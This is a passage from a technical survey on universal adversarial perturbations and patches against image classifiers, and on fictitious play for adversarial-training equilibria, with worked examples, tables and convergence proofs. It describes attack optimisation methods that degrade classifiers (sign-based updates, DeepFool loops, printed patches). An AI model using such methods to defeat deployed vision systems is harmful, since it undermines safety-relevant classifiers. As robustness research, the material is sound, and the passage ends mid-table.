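The two rules can move ξ in opposite directions. Suppose three images have gradients of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 at some pixel value. The first rule averages the signs of the gradients, so it moves ξ down by α/3, because two of the three are negative. The second takes the sign of the average gradient, which is positive, so it moves ξ up by α. Only the second uses the gradient of the average loss. The attacker in the 2018 algorithm uses the first rule, which gives every image the same influence at every pixel, however little the loss on that image would change. It therefore does not quite maximise the quantity that defines the game.

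The second rule also loses information by taking signs. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, give the example of a pixel whose gradient is −0.01 on one batch and 1.00 on the next. The two signed steps cancel, even though the gradients sum to 0.99, which strongly favors moving up. Larger batches make the gradients steadier, but very large ones tended to produce perturbations that worked less well on new images. Liu, Zhong and colleagues instead make trial updates on small batches, add up the raw gradients, and then take one step using the sign of the sum. The rule that Pérolat and colleagues use takes a sign for every image, so it should lose even more information.

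The choice of optimiser can matter more than these details. Shafahi and colleagues used 160 steps and a budget of 8 to attack an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 95.2%. Plain gradient ascent reduced universal accuracy to 42.6%, while the sign-based rule reduced it to 13.8%, the momentum optimiser to 13.1% and Adam to 13.3%.

### The DeepFool-based procedure

The universal perturbations in the original 2016 experiments came from a different method, which handles one image at a time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with v = 0 and go through the training images in order. If v already changes the label of image xᵢ, they skip that image. Otherwise they look for the shortest extra step Δv that takes xᵢ + v across the decision boundary, add it to v, and project v back to within the budget. They repeat these passes until the fooling rate on the training images exceeds a chosen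 target.

DeepFool, an earlier per-input attack, computes Δv. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. A pass through m images may therefore require up to m optimisations, each with several gradient calculations.

DeepFool also has a different goal, which is to change whatever label the network currently gives. It never uses the correct label, and it stops once the label changes, even if the loss could be raised further. Pérolat and colleagues gave this as their reason for using gradient ascent, since their attacker has to maximise a loss. The DeepFool procedure is also not guaranteed to stop, because a step that changes the label of one image can restore the label of another, and the projection can undo part of any step.

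It is still used. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) applies it to radio signals, partly because DeepFool is deterministic, so the same conditions always produce the same perturbation. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), on attacks against network intrusion detectors, keeps the loop over single samples but replaces DeepFool with one gradient step of fixed length.

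Shafahi and colleagues compared the two approaches on ImageNet. Both methods received the same 5,000 training images, ten passes through them and a budget of 10. The accuracies are for validation images, which neither method had used:

| | InceptionV1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Universal accuracy, DeepFool-based | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Universal accuracy, batch gradients | 19.8% | 22.5% |
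| Run time, DeepFool-based | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Run time, batch gradients | 482 s | 953 s |

The gradient method was about 20 times as fast on one network and 6 times as fast on the other, and its perturbations did far more damage. The difference in speed is convincing, but the difference in damage probably depends on the fixed number of passes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported a fooling rate of 78.9% on GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, using twice as many images and their own stopping rule. Only 21.1% of the images kept their label, so the universal accuracy cannot have been much higher than that. The same reasoning applies to VGG16, where the fooling rate was 78.3%. Given enough time and data, the older procedure seems to get close to the newer one's results.

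### When a few images dominate the average

Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a universal attacker may prefer a few very confident errors to many mild ones, which Mummadi and colleagues call a winner-takes-all tendency. The gradient strengthens this tendency. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the derivative of the loss with respect to that label's score is −(1 − p). Its size is 0.99 for an image that the attack has fooled with p = 0.01, but only 0.01 for an image that the network still classifies correctly with 99% confidence. Images that are already misclassified therefore tend to have the most influence on the attacker's next step, even though raising their loss further adds no errors.

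The remedy is to clip the loss, replacing ℓ with min(ℓ, β) for some threshold β. Once the loss on an image passes β, its gradient becomes zero and the image stops affecting the update to ξ. It contributes again if a later change to ξ brings its loss back below β. Shafahi and colleagues used β = 9 and found that clipping made the attack on Inception-V3, a later ImageNet network, more successful. Mummadi and colleagues used −log 0.2, about 1.61, so their attack gains nothing from pushing the probability of the correct label below 0.2.

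These thresholds are very different. A loss of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001, so β = 9 removes only the most extreme cases. Take again the choice between one error in ten images with a loss of 10 and ten errors with a loss of 0.9 each. The average loss that the attacker sees is then:

| | One error in ten | Ten errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Clipped at 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
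| Clipped at 1.61 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

At β = 9 the attacker's objective is the same for both, and only the lower threshold makes it clearly higher for ten errors. But a low threshold can also clip the loss before an image is misclassified. With ten classes, a network can give the correct label a probability of 0.2 and still be right, if the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally. The clipped loss then doesn't increase if the attacker lowers that probability further.

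The attacker can also replace cross-entropy with another loss. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) reports that cross-entropy gave lower fooling rates for universal attacks aimed at a particular label because it involves the scores of all classes. A loss that used only the relevant scores, and limited them so that no image counted too much, generally did better.

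### Universal patches

A patch attacker can change the pixels it covers as much as it likes, but it doesn't know where in the image the patch will end up. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dealt with this by putting the uncertainty inside the average. Let A(ξ, x, t) be the image x with the patch ξ pasted over it, where t stands for a random position, rotation and scale. Their attacker solves

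max over ξ of E[ log P(target label | A(ξ, x, t)) ]

with the average taken over images and over t. The patch therefore has to work against many backgrounds and in many positions. In one demonstration they put a printed patch on a table next to a banana. The network had been 97% confident that it saw a banana, and with the patch it was 99% confident that it saw a toaster.

Pasting is a differentiable operation, so the attacker can trace the gradient from the altered image back through the rotation and scaling to the pixels of the patch. Pérolat and colleagues use this update:

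ξₖ₊₁ = E_t[ ξₖ + (α/|B|) · Σ_{i in B} ∇_ξ ℓ(f(A(ξₖ, xᵢ, t)), yᵢ) ]

The patch attacker's update uses neither the sign of the gradient nor a projection, because the patch has no perturbation budget. A real patch must still keep its pixel values within the range that a printer or an image file allows. An attacker cannot calculate the average over all placements exactly, so in practice it samples them. Pérolat and colleagues also mention a second term in the patch attacker's objective, which favours one fixed class, but their formula leaves it out. Their patches were circles with a diameter of 0.4 times the image size on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 times on ImageNet, which cover about 13% and 20% of a square image.

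Because the expectation is inside the maximum, the attacker chooses the patch before its position is drawn at random. An attacker who can also choose the position is more dangerous, because a classifier that resists patches in typical positions could still have a weak spot that random placement seldom hits. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) studies such an attacker, who fits both the content and the position of the patch to each image.

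Gradient ascent on a single patch can also easily get trapped in a local optimum, as *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) warns. That paper instead keeps a varied collection of patches and aims each at a randomly chosen label so that they don't all converge on the same pattern. For small universal perturbations, the survey by Chaubey and colleagues describes attackers that train a second network to turn random numbers into perturbations. One of these methods adds a loss term that rewards the network for producing perturbations with different effects. This gives the attacker a distribution of perturbations, which is closer to the mixed strategy that an equilibrium usually requires.

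### The case for a non-zero-sum game

Robey and colleagues object to cross-entropy because an attacker can raise the loss without causing any errors, even on a single image. A low enough loss rules out an error, but a higher loss does not guarantee one.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has three classes and two inputs. Its scores at the point (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the attacker may move the point (0, −1), which belongs to class 1, by a distance of at most 0.8. The scores are theirs, and the losses follow from them:

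| | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | correct |
| Move that maximises the loss | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | correct |
| Move towards class 3 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

The attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the move that brings all three scores close together, and misses the one that causes an error.

One proposal is for the attacker to maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, instead of cross-entropy. The attacker runs a separate attack for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the attacker has found an error, and if the true maximum is not positive, no error exists within the budget. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

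The experiments tested the idea only with per-input perturbations. As an attack on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the method came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, in about a fifth of the time. The benefit for training was smaller. With ten attack steps each, the best network from ordinary adversarial training classified 44.4% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 44.3% for the best network from this method. At the end of training, this method did better, at 44.1% against 42.6%, because its robustness didn't decline in the later stages.

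Their objection also applies to universal attacks, since a universal attack on a dataset of one image is a per-input attack. An attacker that uses clipped losses still makes the same mistake, because both losses in the example are below 1 and so below both thresholds.

The guarantee that comes with their remedy does not hold for many images, because the attacker has to add up the margins, and margins have no upper limit either. One misclassified image with a margin of 10 and nine correctly classified images with margins of −0.1 give a total of 9.1. Ten misclassified images with margins of 0.5 give only 5, so the attacker again prefers one error to ten.

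Limiting the margin helps with both problems. Let Mᵢ be the largest margin of any wrong class on image i. Then min(Mᵢ, 1) is at most 1 if the classifier is wrong on that image and at most 0 if it is right, so

(1/N) · Σᵢ min(Mᵢ, 1) ≤ error rate

An attacker who raises the left side to 0.6 has caused errors on at least 60% of the images. The left side can still be far below the actual error rate, because a few images with very negative margins can lower it a lot.

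Clipped cross-entropy has a similar but weaker property. When a classifier with K classes is right, it gives the correct label a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. If the threshold β is above log K, then

error rate ≥ (average clipped loss − log K) / (β − log K)

For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, log K is about 6.9. This is below β = 9, so the attacker is maximising a rescaled lower bound on the error rate, as Robey and colleagues recommend, but the bound is useless until the average loss exceeds 6.9. For CIFAR-10, log K is 2.3, which is already above the threshold of 1.61, so clipping there gives no guarantee about the error rate. The lower threshold spreads the attack over more images but doesn't ensure that any of them is misclassified. Clipping is best understood as a remedy for the winner-takes-all problem, and it only partly answers the objection of Robey and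 colleagues.

Some universal attacks already use margins. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) compares the log-probabilities of the most probable wrong class and the correct class, for perturbations shared by all images of one class.

If the attacker maximises a clipped loss or a margin while the classifier minimises ordinary cross-entropy, the game is no longer zero-sum and the minimax theorem doesn't apply. If both players use the clipped loss, the game remains zero-sum, but the classifier gets no gradient from the images on which it does worst. Mummadi and colleagues explicitly allow the attacker's loss to differ from the classifier's.

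### What a weak attacker does to the game

A weak attack makes the measured universal risk too low. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference between the true and the measured risk the classifier's obscurity to that attack.

In a game, an error in the attacker's search affects the classifier's choice as well as the measured loss. In the two-by-two example, f₁ has a loss of 0.1 against ξ₁ and 0.7 against ξ₂, and f₂ has losses of 0.5 and 0.1. If the attacker's search always ends at ξ₁, the classifier chooses f₁, with an apparent worst-case loss of 0.1. Its true worst-case loss is 0.7, so f₂, with a worst case of 0.5, would have been the better choice. The computed duality gap, which is meant to measure how far the players are from equilibrium, is also zero, because the search finds no better perturbation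 for the attacker.

Training makes this more likely because it rewards anything that lowers the loss against the perturbations the attacker finds. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust, or by making its gradients useless for finding harmful perturbations. Uesato and colleagues tested for the second with an attack that uses no gradients. It compares the loss at pairs of nearby points in random directions and moves toward higher loss. One defence for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 75% under the attack used to evaluate it and below 10% under stronger attacks. A defence for ImageNet fell from 75% to 0%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its original 47%. All of these attacks computed a separate perturbation for each input.

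Universal attacks have improved just as much. On VGG-16, with a budget of 10 and 10,000 training images, the DeepFool-based procedure left 21.7% of labels unchanged, and the method of Liu and colleagues left 1.6%. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, plain gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 42.6%, and the strongest attack of Shafahi and colleagues reduced it to 9.2%. Testing that network with gradient ascent alone would have overestimated its accuracy under universal perturbations by a factor of more than four.

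## Fictitious play and how fast it finds an equilibrium

Two players who always play an exact best response can fail to reach an equilibrium if each responds only to the other's latest move. In the two-by-two example, play cycles forever through f₁, ξ₂, f₂ and ξ₁.

Averaging over the cycle doesn't solve the problem. Each player uses each option half the time, and an equal mixture of f₁ and f₂ has a loss of 0.3 against ξ₁ and 0.4 against ξ₂. Its worst-case loss is therefore 0.4, while the equilibrium mixture, with 40% f₁, guarantees a loss of at most 0.34. Repeating the cycle doesn't close this gap.

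### Alternating best responses in adversarial training

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that a similar cycle can occur in adversarial training. The labels y are +1 and −1, and their linear classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum wᵀx. It is trained to minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx), plus a penalty on large weights. Each input feature xᵢ has mean yμᵢ, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or beyond.

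Take a feature with an average of 0.01 in class +1 and a budget of 0.02 in the same units. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker moves its average down to −0.01. The retrained classifier gives it a negative weight, so the attacker pushes the other way, to 0.03, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues showed that no weight on a non-robust feature can keep the same sign for two rounds in a row. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the weights never converge. (The attack is not universal, because it moves the two classes in opposite directions, but it shifts all inputs of one class equally.)

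The game has an equilibrium in which the attacker moves the average of each non-robust feature exactly to zero, which makes the feature useless, and the classifier gives it no weight. Pushing harder would make the feature informative again with the opposite sign. An attacker who can only push by the full 0.02 could get the same average by mixing, moving the feature down three quarters of the time and up the other quarter.

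In an experiment with 2,000 weak features of this kind and one strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time, alternating training gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. The worst-case loss of a linear classifier has a formula, and training directly on it gave about 70% on both. On MNIST, when distinguishing 0 from 1 at a budget of 64, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the direct method.

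*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that theoretical results about the equilibria of adversarial training rest on toy models such as this one. Another MNIST experiment also suggests that ordinary training may suffer less. When Balcan and colleagues took only one gradient step per round, alternating training was about as robust as the direct method. A second step lowered its accuracy under attack by 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. The damage seems to grow as the classifier gets closer to a full best response. Standard adversarial training takes one step per attack. Hamm and Mehra's networks were trained closer to a full best response in the retraining rounds where they lost their resistance to earlier attacks.

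### Brown's procedure

George W. Brown proposed fictitious play in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. In this method, each player gives equal weight to all of the opponent's past moves.

Let M be the table of losses, with a row for each classifier and a column for each perturbation. The count vector xₜ records how often the classifier has played each of its options in the first t rounds, and yₜ does the same for the attacker. Both start at zero. In round t + 1:

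1. The classifier finds the smallest entry of M·yₜ, plays that option and adds one to its count.
2. The attacker finds the largest entry of xₜ₊₁ᵀ·M, plays that option and adds one to its count.

Each entry of M·yₜ is the total loss that one classifier would have had against all the perturbations played so far. Dividing by t would turn the counts into frequencies and the totals into averages without changing which option is best, so the player is best-responding to the opponent's average play. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) note in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that the procedure has no step size to tune and that each player only has to remember one number per option.

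In this version the players take turns, so the attacker already knows the classifier's new move. According to Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Brown defined the process this way, although nearly all later work lets both players move at once. In the simultaneous version, the attacker uses xₜ instead of xₜ₊₁ in the second step.

Write x̂ and ŷ for the two players' frequencies so far. The duality gap is

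gap = max over j of (x̂ᵀM)ⱼ − min over i of (Mŷ)ᵢ

The first term is the worst-case loss of the classifier's mixture. The second is the lowest loss any classifier could have against the attacker's mixture. The value of the game lies between them, so a gap of 0.01 means the mixture's worst-case loss is within 0.01 of the lowest possible.

### Ten rounds by hand

The table shows the procedure on the two-by-two example. Both players break ties by choosing the lower-numbered option. The totals are those each player sees just before choosing, and the last three columns describe the position at the end of the round.

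| Round | Totals for f₁, f₂ | Classifier | Totals for ξ₁, ξ₂ | Attacker | Share of f₁ | Share of ξ₁ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | f₁ | 0.1, 0.7 | ξ₂ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.1 | f₂ | 0.6, 0.8 | ξ₂ | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 1.4, 0.2 | f₂ | 1.1, 0.9 | ξ₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 1.5, 0.7 | f₂ | 1.6, 1.0 | ξ₁ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 1.6, 1.2 | f₂ | 2.1, 1.1 | ξ₁ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.080 |
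| 6 | 1.7, 1.7 | f₁ | 2.2, 1.8 | ξ₁ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 1.8, 2.2 | f₁ | 2.3, 2.5 | ξ₂ | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 2.5, 2.3 | f₂ | 2.8, 2.6 | ξ₁ | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 2.6, 2.8 | f₁ | 2.9, 3.3 | ξ₂ | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 3.3, 2.9 | f₂ | 3.4, 3.4 | ξ₁ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.000 |

In round 4, the history changes the classifier's choice for the first time. The attacker has just played ξ₁, and a classifier that answered only this move would switch to f₁. But the attacker had already played ξ₂ twice, and over all three moves f₁ would have had a total loss of 1.5 and f₂ only 0.7, so the classifier stays with f₂.

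After ten rounds the frequencies are exactly those of the equilibrium, 0.4 and 0.6, but they match exactly only because the table uses round numbers. Both players' totals are now tied, as they were at the start, so round 11 repeats round 1 and the same ten moves recur forever. Round 11 raises the share of f₁ to 0.45. Each move changes the frequencies less as the history grows, and the gap after t rounds is never more than 0.6/t.

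If both players move simultaneously, starting with f₁ and ξ₁, the classifier has used f₁ only twice after ten rounds and the gap is 0.08. The frequencies still approach 0.4 and 0.6, but more slowly.

A defender therefore has to use the whole mixture, not just the classifier that the procedure picks next. An attacker who knows the procedure can predict that pick and answer f₁ with ξ₂ and f₂ with ξ₁. The running totals for f₁ and f₂ then stay nearly tied, which happens when ξ₁ makes up 60% of the attacks. The defender plays f₂ in those rounds and f₁ in the others, so its average loss is 0.58, the same as against an attacker who sees the random draw. Playing f₁ or f₂ in every round against the same attacks would have given 0.34. The defender's regret, which is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single option in hindsight, therefore grows by 0.24 per round without end.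 Abernethy and colleagues point out that fictitious play has no regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. Its averages converge because the opponent follows the same procedure.

### Robinson's proof

Brown conjectured that the averages converge, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the gap goes to zero in every finite zero-sum game. Her proof covers both the alternating and simultaneous versions, with any way of breaking ties. She also remarked that the alternating version seemed faster in numerical examples.

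The proof works with the gap multiplied by t, which is the attacker's largest total minus the classifier's smallest. Call this number G. It is enough to show that G grows more slowly than εt for any small ε. Robinson assumes that the theorem holds for all smaller tables and divides the play into long blocks of T rounds. There are two cases:

- **Every option of both players is a best response at some point in the block.** No total changes by more than a per round, where a is the largest absolute entry in the table. An option that was best at some point in the block therefore cannot have fallen far behind by its end. It follows that G is at most 4aT at the end of the block, no matter how many rounds came before.
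- **Some option is never a best response in the block.** Deleting that option would change nothing, so the players are in effect playing a smaller game. By assumption, G then grows by less than εT/2 if T is large enough.

After the last block of the first kind, G starts from at most 4aT and grows by less than ε/2 per round. The gap is therefore below ε once t reaches 8aT/ε.

The same argument gives a rate. Adding one option to the table multiplies the number of rounds needed by roughly 1/ε. A table with one row and one column has zero gap, and expanding it to m rows and n columns takes m + n − 2 additions. The gap after t rounds is therefore at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). Daskalakis and Pan (2014) state this bound explicitly in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. The guarantee is very weak, since with ten options per player, and ignoring constants, reaching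 a gap of 0.01 could take 10³⁶ rounds.

Convergence of the gap doesn't imply that the frequencies settle on one mixture. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games with many equilibria. One of Moon's examples is equivalent to the following game:

| | ξ₁ | ξ₂ | ξ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f₁** | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **f₂** | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Any mixture with between 25% and 75% f₁ guarantees a loss of 0.75, which is the best possible. Moon proved that when play starts without a history, the classifier's frequencies approach this range but never converge to a single point in it, whatever the tie-breaking rule. This doesn't harm the defender, because all these mixtures have the same guarantee. But if the defender stops only when the mixture stops changing, play may never end, so the gap is a better stopping criterion.

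### Karlin's conjecture and the role of ties

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at the much faster rate of t^(−1/2) in all games, with only the constant depending on the game. Rock-paper-scissors shows where such a rate can come from. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, finds that when both players break ties in the same fixed order, both play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The runs get longer because an option with a long record of success needs more bad rounds to lose its lead.

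After m runs, the players have completed 1 + 3 + 5 + … = m² rounds. The largest total has grown to only about 2m/3, since it rises only when the players switch. In a symmetric game like this one, the gap is twice the largest total divided by the number of rounds, which gives

2 · (2m/3) / m² = 4/(3m) = 4/(3√t)

A gap of 0.01 therefore takes about 18,000 rounds.

Later researchers had other reasons to expect this rate. Many related learning methods achieve t^(−1/2), and Harris showed in 1998 that a continuous-time version of fictitious play achieves 1/t. For 55 years nobody proved Karlin's conjecture or found a counterexample.

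Daskalakis and Pan then found one in a simple game. Each player chooses one of n options, and one player pays the other 1 if the choices match and nothing if they don't. The totals in this game are whole numbers, so there are many ties. They broke these ties to keep the run slow, and the gap shrank only as t^(−1/n). They built the run for three options by embedding long stretches of a slow run for two, and handled larger n the same way.

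This disproved what they called the strong form of the conjecture, which allows any tie-breaking. The weak form, with ties broken at random or in a fixed order, remained open. Their simulations with random tie-breaking suggested a rate of t^(−1/2), both in this game and in games with random payoffs.

Further results supported the weak form. Abernethy and colleagues proved a rate of t^(−1/2) for tables with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, if each player breaks ties in a fixed order. Daskalakis and Pan's game is of this type, so its slow convergence came from the tie-breaking. Abernethy and colleagues also showed that the rate in that game cannot be better than t^(−1/2). In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld (2025) reports the same rate for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors when both players start the same way, with any tie-breaking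 rule.

### Slow games without ties

In 2025 Wang disproved the weak form as well, with a 10-by-10 table on which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). No ties occur after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule can improve this rate.

Wang's game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in the first copy for a long phase, then moves to the second, the third, and back to the first. While the players are in one copy, the payoffs that link the copies gradually raise the totals of the next copy and lower those of the previous one. The next copy's totals overtake the current copy's exactly when the phase should end.

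The links also change the differences between the three totals within each copy. When play returns to a copy, these differences match an earlier stage of rock-paper-scissors than the one where play left off. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the largest total grows more and more slowly as the runs get longer. Returning each copy to an earlier stage, where the runs are shorter, keeps the total growing faster. Phase k lasts on the order of k² rounds and raises the largest total by about k. After K phases, the players have completed about K³ rounds and the largest total is about K², so the gap is of order 1/K, or t^(−1/3), where t is the number of rounds.

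The tenth option only sets the right starting totals. Both players choose it in the first round and never again. Wang found suitable numbers for the links by brute-force search.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, generalized this. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they give a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player on which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after a prescribed first move. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly enlarge the game. Each enlargement leaves the old game intact and adds one option that ends a long stretch of the old play, and others that restore the differences between the totals so that another stretch can begin. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

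It follows that no single exponent works for all games. The next table translates the rates into numbers of rounds, ignoring constants:

| Rate | Options per player in the 2026 games | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | 4 | 10² | 10⁴ |
| t^(−1/3) | 11 | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| t^(−1/4) | 20 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| t^(−1/8) | 76 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |

Even the best of these rates would require a lot of computation for a classifier. Pérolat and colleagues used two million image gradients to compute a single best response for the attacker on CIFAR-10. If each round took that many, the attacker alone would need 2 × 10¹⁰ gradients for 10⁴ rounds and 2 × 10¹² for 10⁶ rounds.

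The slow games are carefully constructed, and in simulations so far, fictitious play has converged much faster on games with random payoffs. But nobody has proved Karlin's rate for random games, and there is no general test for whether a game is fast or slow. A game between image classifiers and perturbations has a lot of structure, so results on random games are only weak evidence about it.

### Faster variants

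Counting the opponent's latest move twice can speed up fictitious play. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, proved that this optimistic variant converges at a rate of 1/t in two-by-two games whose only equilibrium has both players mixing. In their experiments on two games with fifteen options per player, total regret also stayed roughly constant over 10,000 rounds, which corresponds to the same rate.

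Taking turns does not achieve this in general. In matching pennies, where one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed that the regret of alternating play grows at least as fast as √t from nearly all the starting mixtures they considered. The ten-round cycle in the example above is therefore unusually favorable.

Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, change the step size instead. In ordinary fictitious play, each new best response gets a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the average. Their "almost greedy" variant picks the weight η that minimizes the new duality gap.

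A completely greedy rule can get stuck. Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper, and the best weight for it is 2/3. Paper and scissors are equally good responses to the resulting mixture. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, η is zero because moving further towards paper doesn't reduce the gap, and play stops far from equilibrium. The almost greedy variant avoids this by requiring η to be at least some tiny number δ, which is enough to break the tie.

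Markakis and Santorinaios state that the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/(κT) after T rounds, where κ depends on the game, until it levels off at order √(δ/κ). They could not bound κ. The proof also uses κ as a lower bound on a ratio, although they define it as the largest value of that ratio, so the experiments support the rate better than the theorem does. On a random game with 50 options per player, their method reduced the gap to 10⁻⁴ in just over four seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds.

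The method would be hard to use with neural networks. Choosing η requires knowing how the best responses change between the old mixture and the new one. The search for η takes around 50 trial values to reach full machine accuracy, which takes little compute when finding a best response means finding the largest entry in a list. For a neural network, each trial could require another training run and another attack.

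### What the theorems assume

Robinson's theorem applies to games with a finite payoff table. The game between networks and perturbations is finite on a computer, but m + n is so large that the exponent in t^(−1/(m+n−2)) is practically zero, which makes the bound useless. Fictitious play also converges with infinitely many options if the payoffs are continuous and the sets of options are compact, but neither result gives a useful rate for this game.

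The need for exact best responses is a more serious problem, because neither training nor the attack reliably finds one. A version of the convergence theorem covers inaccurate responses, but averaging over the history cannot make up for a perturbation that the attacker's search always misses. If the attacker in the two-by-two example only ever finds ξ₁, the measured gap is zero but the true gap is 0.6.

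Robinson's theorem also requires the game to be zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a non-zero-sum game with three options per player in which the averages of fictitious play never converge. The theorem therefore does not guarantee convergence if the attacker maximises a clipped loss or a margin while the classifier minimises ordinary cross-entropy. Fictitious play may still converge in such a game, but showing this needs a separate argument.

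Finally, the theorems assume a bilinear payoff, meaning that the expected loss x̂ᵀMŷ is linear in each player's frequencies. This holds for neural networks, however complicated the loss is as a function of their parameters, as long as the defender draws one of the past networks at random with the right frequency. It would not hold if the defender averaged the networks' parameters, because the resulting network can behave quite differently from any of the originals. Averaging the networks' label probabilities is still safe for cross-entropy. Whether the defender draws a network or averages probabilities, it has to keep every network the procedure has produced, up to 10,000 of them after 10,000 rounds.

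## Fictitious play with neural networks: the 2018 algorithm and its tests

Fictitious play adds a new network to the defender's collection every round. Pérolat and colleagues first write the procedure for their game in this exact form. They then replace the collection with a single network and test this version.

### The exact scheme

Let D₀ be the clean training set and Dⱼ the training set with perturbation ξⱼ added to every image. The first classifier, f₀, minimises the loss on D₀. In round n, both players respond to the earlier rounds:

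- **Attacker:** ξₙ maximises (1/n) · [L(f₀, D_ξ) + … + L(fₙ₋₁, D_ξ)]
- **Classifier:** fₙ minimises (1/n) · [L(f, D₀) + … + L(f, Dₙ₋₁)]

In round 3, for example, the attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most harm on average to f₀, f₁ and f₂. The classifier trains on equal parts of clean images, images with ξ₁ and images with ξ₂. Neither player responds to the other's move from the same round, so this is the simultaneous version of fictitious play. At the end, the defender draws one of the n + 1 classifiers f₀, …, fₙ with equal probability.

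The clean images count as the attacker's first move, a perturbation of zero, and their share of the training data falls as 1/n. In round 1 they are the only training data, so f₁ has the same objective as f₀. After 45 rounds, 2 of the 46 classifiers in the final draw have therefore never trained on a nonzero perturbation.

The attacker's history takes up far less memory than the classifier's. A perturbation for CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The network that Pérolat and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has eleven convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with about 8 million parameters, so it takes as much memory as about 2,500 perturbations. They give the memory needed to store past classifiers as the main reason direct fictitious play is impractical, since every one must be kept in fast memory to make predictions.

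For the CIFAR network, the obstacle does not look very large. At four bytes per parameter, one copy takes about 32 megabytes and 46 copies take about 1.5 gigabytes. Attacking the mixture also need not become slower as it grows, because the attacker can draw one stored network at random for each batch and its gradient will be right on average. Pérolat and colleagues could therefore have run the exact procedure on CIFAR-10 and compared it with the shortcut, but they report no such comparison. The obstacle is greater for larger networks, and for a defender who has to install the whole collection on every device.

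### One network for all past objectives

The shortcut starts from the observation that the attacker only needs to know the classifier's mixture. Let Cᵢ(f) be the objective that fᵢ minimises in round i, which is the average loss over D₀, …, Dᵢ₋₁, and let C₀(f) be the loss on D₀. The mixture is a random draw from the minimisers of C₀, …, Cₙ. Pérolat and colleagues replace it with one network, f̃ₙ, that minimises the average of these objectives:

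(1/(n + 1)) · [C₀(f) + C₁(f) + … + Cₙ(f)]

This amounts to ordinary training on a weighted mixture of clean and perturbed images. For n = 4, the weights are:

| Objective | Clean images | ξ₁ | ξ₂ | ξ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
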